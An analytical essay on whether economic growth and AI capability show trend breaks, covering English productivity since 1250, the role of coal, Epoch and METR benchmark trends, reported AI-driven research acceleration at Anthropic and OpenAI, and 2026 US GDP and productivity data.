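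Even with perfect production records, researchers would have to choose whose purchases to use when measuring living standards. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, the economic historian Anton Howes cites a comparison by Gregory Clark that shows how much this matters. Measured by what a farm labourer bought at the time, English workers' living standards fell after the Middle Ages and didn't pass their earlier level until the nineteenth century. They improved steadily from about 1500 if measured by what a middle-class American buys today.

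The world also has only one history, and Roodman's model allows for very large shocks. Garfinkel recalls that when Roodman reruns the model from 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before the year 1 in something like a quarter of cases. A single record could therefore look quite irregular even if the model were right. Regions that had no contact before 1500 would provide several histories to compare, and Roodman considered using them. But Eurasia makes up most of the world total, so testing it separately adds little, and the atlas has only seven dates up to 1500 for the Americas. Estimates of the Americas' population in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty, according to Book and Sword.

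## How sudden the Industrial Revolution was, and what caused it

World figures from before 1800 are mostly guesses, but England has wage and population records going back to the thirteenth century. These records show that growth sped up in at least two steps, about two centuries apart. Even the faster rate was low by modern standards.

### Measuring productivity through a plague

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English TFP from 1250 to 1870 without using records of output. (The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the final version in 2025.) Their main data are unskilled building workers' wages and population size, averaged by decade. The population figures before 1540 rely on manor records and penny tax payments. From 1760, the data also include land rents and an estimate of the capital stock.

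Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity. After a plague the survivors have more land each, so wages rise even though nobody has invented anything. In its simplest form, the method corrects for this as follows:

$$\text{productivity growth}=\text{wage growth}+\alpha\times\text{population growth}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the percentage by which wages fall when the population rises by 1 per cent. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate it from the Black Death of 1348, because the plague cut the population for reasons that had little to do with the economy. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s, when a new law was meant to hold wages at their old level, and get an $\alpha$ of 0.7. So if the population doubles and wages don't change, productivity must have risen by 62 per cent (a factor of $2^{0.7}$).

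In 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly the same as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population started to rise together.

The fuller versions of the model add capital and allow land to become less important after 1760. All of them have zero growth before 1600.

| What the model includes | Growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | Growth per decade after 1810 | Doubling time before and after |
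|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and population | 4% | 19% | 175 and 37 years |
| Capital as well | 3% | 16% | 230 and 44 years |
| Capital and the falling role of land | 2% | 5% | 350 and 140 years |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last row. At 5 per cent a decade, productivity rises by about 0.5 per cent a year, or 22 per cent over a working life of forty years. Productivity less than doubled between 1500 and 1850.

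The model assumes a break in 1810 and estimates only the date of an earlier one, so these figures can't date the Industrial Revolution. In the simplest version, there is a 60 per cent chance that the earlier break came before 1640, and the fuller versions also favour 1600. The size of the 1810 break is uncertain too, because the 95 per cent ranges for growth overlap, at 1 to 4 per cent a decade before it and 3 to 8 per cent a decade after it.

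The results also changed between drafts. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gives growth of 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810, while another early draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* gives 3 per cent until 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770. The start date of 1600 stayed the same through all these revisions.

Other methods have produced very different results. The economic historian Gregory Clark, who supplied much of the data, had estimated that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the difference to Clark's best-known series, in which an error creates a false drop of more than a fifth between 1540 and 1550.

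### A spurt, a slow century and a second acceleration

Historians once described the late eighteenth century as a dramatic take-off. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution. If growth was slower, Britain must already have been richer in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had thought, and some of its growth must have come earlier.

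Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, test this account using annual GDP estimates from 1270 to 1913. The estimates cover England until 1700, then Britain, and the United Kingdom from 1870.

| Period | Growth of GDP per person a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 83 years |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 260 years |
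| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 68 years |

The first row leaves out a one-time increase of 36 per cent in the level of income per person after the Black Death, which didn't change the growth rate.

Income per person rose by about 45 per cent between 1663 and 1707. A forecast that assumed growth would continue at that rate would have been wrong for more than a century. This uneven path fits an account with separate breaks in growth more easily than one of smooth acceleration, though one country's history is only a small part of the world total that Roodman models.

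Total output grew faster than output per person because the population was growing too. On Crafts and Mills's preferred curves, GDP growth peaked at 2.3 per cent a year in 1857 and industrial growth at 3 per cent in 1842. At those rates, GDP doubles in about 31 years and industrial output in about 23. Even at its peak, GDP growth was less than a tenth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

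Crafts and Mills chose their break dates by eye, starting from a historical account of the same data, so Hansen's objection to testing a date picked with hindsight applies. Crafts and Mills also mention a study that uses a series running to 2011, allows two breaks, and dates them to 1582 and 1853. Philippon's dates are about 1650 and 1830. Even two centuries later, therefore, estimates of when industrial growth began differ by about thirty years.

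The narrow 95 per cent ranges for these growth rates, such as 0.97 to 1.09 per cent a year after 1822, depend on the assumption that the growth rate was constant between the chosen dates. When Crafts and Mills let the trend change gradually instead, the standard errors are about 0.8 percentage points and no difference between periods is statistically significant. The rise in income is not in doubt, since ninety years of growth at 1 per cent a year made people about two and a half times as rich.

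They also disagree with David Greasley and Les Oxley about what counts as a distinct industrial era. Greasley and Oxley looked for a period in which random shocks to industrial output had permanent effects, and found one from 1780 to 1851. Crafts and Mills think a large rise in trend growth matters more. When they allow the trend to curve, the shocks no longer appear permanent, and industrial growth rises gradually, peaks and falls again, with no single take-off date.

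### From land to coal

The early start counts against the view that growth was started by the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power and made property more secure. But the simplest version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model gives a 27 per cent chance that the first break came in 1680 or later.

They list several developments that fit better. Henry VIII had seized and sold the monasteries' land, printing had made books cheap and literacy common, and overseas trade was expanding. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Timing alone can't show which of these mattered most.

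Whatever started it, this growth could not have raised wages indefinitely, because population would eventually have caught up, as in Kremer's model. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that, with land as important to production as it was before industrialisation, steady productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade would double wages, which could take centuries, and then raise them no further. They suggest this explains how Song China and the Dutch Republic had long golden ages without an industrial revolution.

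Coal loosened this limit. Before then, people got most of their energy from animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed land to grow fodder, food or trees. The historian E. A. Wrigley's figures for England and Wales show how quickly that changed.

| Energy used, in petajoules | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Everything else | 58 | 85 | 90 | 108 | 146 |

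Rents are the main evidence that land became less important. After 1760 the workforce and the amount of capital grew very quickly. If production had still needed land as much as before, landowners could have charged far more for it, but rents rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that land's weight in production fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860.

This shift accounts for the gap between 16 and 5 per cent a decade in the first table. They acknowledge that whether it counts as productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. Because the steam engine was an invention, there is good reason to look at the higher figure, 16 per cent, when asking how much new technology sped up growth.

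The model also holds land's weight constant until about 1770, although coal already supplied half of all energy by 1700. If coal was easing the shortage of land before 1770, the benefit shows up in the model as productivity growth. Some of the growth that began in 1600 may therefore have had the same cause as the later acceleration.

Coal may also have influenced what people invented. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that earlier growth had raised British wages and that coal was cheap in Britain, so machines that burned fuel to save labour were more profitable there than elsewhere.

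### Why steam and wages lagged

Britain used steam engines in the eighteenth century, but Crafts found that their productivity gains came only after 1830. His explanation was that the industries that first used steam were a small part of the economy (Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine).

In growth accounting, a technology's contribution is roughly the extra productivity growth in the industries that use it, multiplied by their share of the economy. Suppose steam raises productivity growth in those industries by 5 percentage points a year. National growth rises by only 0.1 points if they make up 2 per cent of the economy, too little to notice in annual figures, but by a full point if they make up 20 per cent.

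Steam's late effect can be consistent with the finding that land became less important from the 1760s, because coal also heated homes and furnaces and so could replace firewood before steam engines did much of the country's work. Coal use nearly tripled between 1750 and 1800, decades before Crafts finds much effect from steam.

Kishtainy notes that computers raised productivity faster and by more than early steam did. He thinks AI's effects may come sooner still, though they may not be as large as optimists expect. The history of steam therefore gives reason to expect a delay before AI raises productivity, but not a delay of sixty years.

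Wages lagged behind productivity as well. They fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, a period known as "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who argued that capitalists took the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause to population growth instead. Their estimate from the Black Death implies that a 50% larger population lowers wages by a quarter unless productivity rises. Their model explains less well why the population grew so fast while wages were flat, since they estimate that even a doubling of income would raise population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade.

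Machines hurt particular groups of workers too. Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked 18 hours a day as their pay collapsed. According to Allen, wages began to keep up with output per worker only after the mid-nineteenth century. His explanation for the delay includes slow investment as well as population growth, so it overlaps with that of Bouscasse and colleagues.

Rich countries are unlikely to have another population boom. But AI systems that do the same work as people would affect wages in a similar way if something else, such as land or energy, stayed scarce.

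### Comparisons with AI from 2025 and 2026

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) notes that industrialising nations pulled ahead of the rest, and considers whether the leaders in AI will do the same. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) quotes the Council's description of AI as "a profound economic inflection point".

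To show the scale of the change, they compare AI investment with railway investment. AI investment added 1.3 per cent to American GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. They say this recalls railway investment during the Industrial Revolution. They couldn't find the same statistic for railways, so in a footnote they give railway investment as a share of American GDP, which rose from 0.2 per cent in 1830 to a peak of 2.6 per cent in 1854. Spread over 24 years, that increase added a little over 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. The AI boom was much faster on this measure, though the AI figure covers only six months.

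But this figure is what companies spent, not what they gained from using AI. It doesn't rule out the lowest forecasts, in which AI raises GDP by around 1 per cent in ten years, although the Council thinks it seems to. Those forecasts mainly concern the gains from use, and investment stops adding to growth when it levels off.

The highest ten-year forecast listed by the Council of Economic Advisers is that GDP will be 20 to 45 per cent higher because of AI, which would add 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. In Britain, growth in GDP per person rose by only about 0.8 percentage points in 1822. The Council's analysis excludes AI that can do everything people do, although it cites a model by Hanson in which such AI makes the economy grow by 45 per cent a year.

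Cowen thinks the same history supports modest forecasts. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, he puts British growth at about 0.6 per cent a year from 1760 to 1780 and 2.4 per cent from 1831 to 1873. Each step had to wait for others. A steel factory, for example, might need a railway, which needed agreement on gauges. He guesses that AI will add a quarter to half a percentage point to American growth.

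However, Cowen's own figures show growth quadrupling. What the Industrial Revolution implies for growth today depends on whether we add Britain's increase to the current rate or scale the current rate up in the same proportion. In Crafts and Mills's figures, British growth per person rose from 0.27 to 1.03 per cent a year. Adding the difference to America's 2 per cent gives 2.8 per cent, while multiplying by the ratio of the two rates gives 7.6 per cent.

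In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) estimate that three industrial revolutions multiplied the rate of economic growth by 2.5, 2.24 and 2.08. They use these factors to build a growth scenario for a climate model. In that scenario, world income per person grows by 4.1 per cent a year in 2100, compared with 1.8 per cent without AI.

The three factors measure different things, although they look consistent. The first is for English TFP, from Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred version, and the other two are for world GDP per person. The table shows what the same method gives for other reasonable choices.

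| What is compared | Growth before | Growth after | Factor | Applied to 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English TFP, with land's role falling | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 4.5% |
| English TFP, from wages and population only | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4.8 | 8.6% |
| British GDP per person, 1707–1822 and 1822–1913 | 0.27% | 1.03% | 3.8 | 6.9% |
| British GDP per person, 1663–1707 and 1822–1913 | 0.84% | 1.03% | 1.2 | 2.2% |
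| World GDP per person, second revolution | 0.54% | 1.20% | 2.2 | 4.0% |
| World GDP per person, third revolution | 1.20% | 2.50% | 2.1 | 3.7% |
| US income per person, before and after 1970 | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1.8% |

The world figures include catch-up growth, whereas America's steady growth since 1870 shows no lasting acceleration in either the second or the third revolution.

The dates matter just as much. Ye and colleagues use 1.2 per cent as both the growth rate after the second revolution, which they date to 1870–1914, and the rate before the third, which starts in 1970. They seem to leave out the decades in between. In Roodman's series, growth in world output slowed from 4.8 to 3.4 per cent a year after 1970. Population growth didn't fall by nearly that much, so growth per person must have slowed just as the third revolution began. The 2.5 per cent also looks high. From 1970 to 2010, output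 in Roodman's series grew by 3.4 per cent a year and population grew by about 1.5 per cent, so output per person grew by roughly 2 per cent.

### Could AI do for labour what coal did for land?

A better analogy starts from the cause of the acceleration. English cities and workshops grew between 1600 and 1800, but a shortage of land limited their growth until coal reduced the need for land. Similarly, the software industry has grown since about 1970 in an economy that still depends on human labour. If AI can replace labour as coal replaced land, it could remove today's main limit on growth, even if technology otherwise improves no faster than before.

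A simple calculation shows how large the effect might be. If population is constant and capital grows in line with output, then

$$\text{output growth}=\frac{\text{TFP growth}}{\text{labour's weight in production}}$$

With TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year and a labour weight of two thirds, output grows by 1.8 per cent a year. Land's weight in England fell by almost half in a century. If AI reduced labour's weight by the same proportion, to about 0.36, growth would nearly double to 3.3 per cent. Explosive growth of 30 per cent would require labour's weight to fall to 0.04, unless AI also sped up invention. These figures leave out any extra growth during the transition, which would be larger if the shift took twenty years instead of a hundred.

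Labour may be harder to replace than land was. Coal could replace a large part of what land provided by supplying heat and power. People do a much wider range of tasks, many of them physical. Kishtainy's examples are poaching eggs, cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers. As incomes rise, people may also spend more on services such as health care, which still need many workers.

Coal also needed very little land, the input it replaced. A mine takes up far less land than the forest that would supply the same energy. AI would replace labour, but its supply chain still uses plenty of it. A data centre may employ few people once it is running, but its costs include the wages of chip designers, factory workers, builders and power engineers. If AI grows to dominate the economy while its suppliers still depend this much on people, a shortage of workers will still limit growth.

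Economists could measure this dependence now, without predicting what AI will be able to do. They would add up the wages paid at each stage of producing AI services, from chip design to electricity generation, and check whether wages are a falling share of the total cost. No one seems to have made a serious estimate yet.

Labour's share of income in the whole economy is a less direct test, and it has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. Land's share fell as coal spread because coal was a good enough substitute for land. But if human tasks are weak links, as Jones and Tonetti argue, automated tasks become so cheap that the remaining human tasks can keep a large share of income. Labour's share could then stay high for decades while machines take over most of the work.

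## Whether measures of AI capability show a break

If weak links can keep automation from showing up in economic figures for decades, tests of AI systems may show a change of pace sooner. In the two best-known long records of such tests, progress seems to speed up in 2024. But neither record measures economic output. A model can get much better at mathematics without any change in GDP, so faster progress on these tests does not mean that economic growth has sped up.

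### One score from forty benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, as models go from getting almost everything wrong to getting almost everything right. To compare models over a longer period, the research organisation Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

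The method resembles marking an exam in which pupils answer different but overlapping sets of questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

$$\text{chance of a correct answer}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If $a$ is 1, one more unit of ability raises that to 73 per cent, and another unit raises it to 88. Epoch then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

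Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* looks for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the best score at each date. It finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, where the lines meet, and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90 per cent.

The pace has stayed close to that in 2026. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data*, a second-hand account, gives 15.5 points a year, and Epoch's own figure in September was 14 points a year since September 2024. The public index therefore has only one apparent break so far.

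The slower line is less certain than the faster one because it starts in December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the true starting score were 5 points lower, the early pace would be about 10 points a year instead of 8, and the acceleration would be closer to 50 per cent than 90. Recent scores are uncertain too. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which covers more than five months of progress at the faster rate.

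### How long a task can a model finish?

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI models on tasks that people have also done. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that models often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, so the time a human expert takes on a task is a good guide to how hard it is for a model. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's research paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

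METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

$$\text{chance of success}=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, so success falls slowly, and the model should still complete a third of tasks that take a person 16 hours.

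Because the curve is so flat, a small error in the success rate changes the estimated horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded at 55 per cent of tasks near its horizon instead of 50, the horizon would have been about 40 per cent longer. The suite also has few long tasks from which to estimate the horizon. The Decoder mentions only 14 samples, which must mean the longer tasks, since the whole suite is much larger. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours.

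METR's update of January 2026 changed the trend by testing the same models on a new set of tasks. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. The doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the estimated growth in horizons from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. Over the whole series since 2019, the doubling time was about 200 days.

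In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, lowering recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. This matters less than the change of tasks, because a 20 per cent cut equals only about a month of progress when horizons double every 89 days. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer, at around four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same figure for the original chart.

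A steadily doubling horizon, like any exponential, looks like a sudden take-off on a linear axis. The table shows how a horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months would look on a chart 10 centimetres tall.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Height on an ordinary axis | 0.2 cm | 1.3 cm | 10 cm |
| Height on a logarithmic axis | 0 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |

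The claim of a break in 2024 is that METR's line bends on the logarithmic axis as well.

### Testing the break in 2024

The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that METR's original suggestion of faster progress in 2024 relied on only six data points. The post accepts the faster trend after the January update but predicts that it will be temporary. Companies had started to use much more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at a task. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can't keep growing faster than the total does. The post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, in which case the acceleration would have raised the level of AI capability without permanently raising its growth rate.

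Epoch chose April 2024 by looking for the date that best fit the data, so Hansen's warning about picking a break with hindsight applies. Its April 2026 report uses a better test, measuring how well curves predict data they were not fitted to. Epoch tries eight curves on four measures: its main index, METR's horizons, the mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fits each curve to the early data, predicts the next six months, adds one more observation and repeats.

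A single straight line predicts poorly on three of the four measures. The best predictor overall is a pair of lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all others. Reasoning models start higher and improve two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also do well on individual measures, so the data can't determine the growth rate or show that the change was sudden. Epoch also calls a single break date a simplification in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index.

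The dates don't quite support the idea that reasoning models caused the break. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the bend in Epoch's index. Epoch dates the bend in METR's horizons to October 2024, just after that release, and puts its size at only 40 per cent. Another LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates the same bend to February or March 2024, about half a year before the release, and notes that several models without this kind of reasoning are already on the faster line. Epoch also says that reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of one another.

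The fourth measure, WeirdML, shows no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused on training models for these conditions, which Epoch thinks may explain the result. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. They also cover many of the same models. Their agreement is good evidence that AI progress sped up on tasks a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

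Nobody knows whether the step from 120 to 130 on Epoch's index is as large an improvement as the step from 140 to 150. If each early point represented twice as much progress as each later one, 8 points a year before 2024 would equal 16 points a year now, and there would be no acceleration. Smoothly stretching the scale could not remove a sharp bend, because the slopes just before and just after it would change by the same factor, but the data are too sparse to show that the bend is sharp.

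An hour of task length has a clearer meaning than an index point, but its economic value also varies. Doubling the horizon from one minute to two hardly changes what a company can hand over to a model, but doubling it from half a day to a full day might change that noticeably. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR tracks the results, reports that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

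The human times are also biased, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people had an eight-hour limit and METR counted only those who finished, which leaves out the slowest people on those tasks. METR has said that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used until the spring of 2026. The best models passed that point this year, so the old chart can't show whether progress has sped up again.

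### A possible second break at Anthropic

AI could cause a second break by doing AI research, which is the feedback loop at the centre of models of explosive growth. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share also measures who does the work, and a company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI without speeding it up.

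Anthropic was more cautious at first about how much AI was speeding up research. Its public risk report from August said AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

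METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the staff involved now think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

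The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025 its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise followed the old trend. That argument is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

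METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI adds about 0.8 times the old pace and everything else adds about 0.2 times. If the pace is only 1.3 times what it was, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace.

Something else may have started the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted.

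In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported far larger gains, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and individual gains needn't speed up the company as much. If AI made 55 per cent of research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company's research would be only about twice as fast overall. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a related argument that writing much more code doesn't speed up research by as much, though some of his colleagues disagree.

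The weakest part of the case is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its willingness to criticise Anthropic is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR objected to an earlier Anthropic risk report for drawing conclusions from a small staff survey. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although Anthropic said they had not.

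Anthropic has since changed its position on the threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably does not meet the threshold. The determination is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

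Epoch's steady 14 or 15 points a year and Anthropic's doubling can both be right. Epoch tracks the best public model from any company, so it misses unreleased ones. Anthropic could also have sped up because it was catching up with its rivals, just as poor countries can grow faster than the richest ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caution that growth may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

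### What OpenAI's everyday research tasks show

In its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, complete real research tasks inside the company on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

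Ramez Naam, who writes about technology, thinks such figures refute the popular forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because those are the ones a computer can mark, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

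The choice of 80 per cent matters a great deal here. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two pairs of figures, and treating each group of tasks as if all of them had a typical length, gives these rough horizons:

| Required success | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50 per cent success rate, the horizon on real research tasks is growing not much more slowly than on METR's tests, though it is several times shorter. At 80 per cent it has hardly grown, as Naam says. The second row is less certain because it extrapolates from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rates. Still, the figures suggest that agents are completing more long tasks without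 becoming much more reliable on short ones. METR finds similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent on its own tests, so tidy tasks and real work may differ most in how much agents' reliability on short tasks is improving.

The 80 per cent row may be more relevant to economic growth, because a company that has to check everything an agent does saves less labour than the agent's best results suggest. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at only 35 per cent of those that involve launching one and 25 per cent of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. If the work needs all three, the task the agents do worst limits how much of it they can complete.

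This evidence is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic. People can work faster with an unreliable assistant, and METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. But the evidence counts against forecasts in which agents soon do the research alone. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

### What would count as a second break

Unlike earlier claims of a break, METR's report named a date, October 2025, before the data that could confirm it were available. Results from November 2026 onwards did not influence that choice, so researchers can use them for a fair test.

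If Anthropic's acceleration spread to the whole frontier, Epoch's index would rise by about 28 points a year instead of 15. The difference would be about 3 points after three months, which is too small to distinguish from the error in a single score, but more than 13 points after a year, which would be hard to miss. To show a break in the trend, the faster pace would also have to continue through several generations of models, because one exceptional model followed by a return to 15 points a year would only be a jump in level. It would also have to appear at more than one company, because a single company's faster pace could be explained by its catching up with the others.

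METR's horizons would be harder to use. If the best model had a horizon of 16 hours and horizons doubled every four months, the horizon a year later would be 128 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. If they doubled every two months instead, it would be 1,024 hours, or about six months of work. To tell the two rates apart, researchers would need to have people spend months on a single test task, or guess how long they would take.

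METR has begun to add longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes some that require judgement. One task, Newsroom America reports, was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faster progress on tasks like these would be stronger evidence of a general break than another record in programming, because computers can't easily mark the answers, which makes it harder for companies to train models for them.

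## Whether output and productivity show a break

Scores on tests of AI models began rising faster in 2024, but American economic growth has shown no similar acceleration so far, although it has had one very good quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts GDP growth from July to September at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, up from a first estimate of 3.4. That is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. It actually rose by about 1.1 per cent in those three months.

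The three quarters before it were weaker. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows a growth rate of 0.2 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, which included a 43-day government shutdown. Growth was then a little over 2 per cent in each of the next two quarters. Over all four quarters, GDP grew by about 2.2 per cent. Chinn (2026), *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, shows a forecast of 2.9 per cent for the last quarter of 2026.

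The 4.3 per cent estimate may also be revised. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains that revised software prices account for much of the revision to investment. BEA raised its estimate of growth before adjusting for inflation by 0.6 points, so about a third of the 0.9-point revision comes from lower estimated prices. The next estimate is due on 23 December.

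### Productivity is back at its long-run average

Output per hour is closer to what AI is supposed to change. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that, by the first official estimate, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter. Output rose by 3.7 per cent and hours worked by only 0.1 per cent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published that estimate on 5 November, before the GDP revision. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76 per cent of GDP. If the whole revision is to their output and hours stay the same, productivity growth would rise by about 1.2 points, to 4.8 per cent. Productivity growth over the past year would then be 2.4 per cent instead of 2.1.

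| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| 1995–2004 | About 3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

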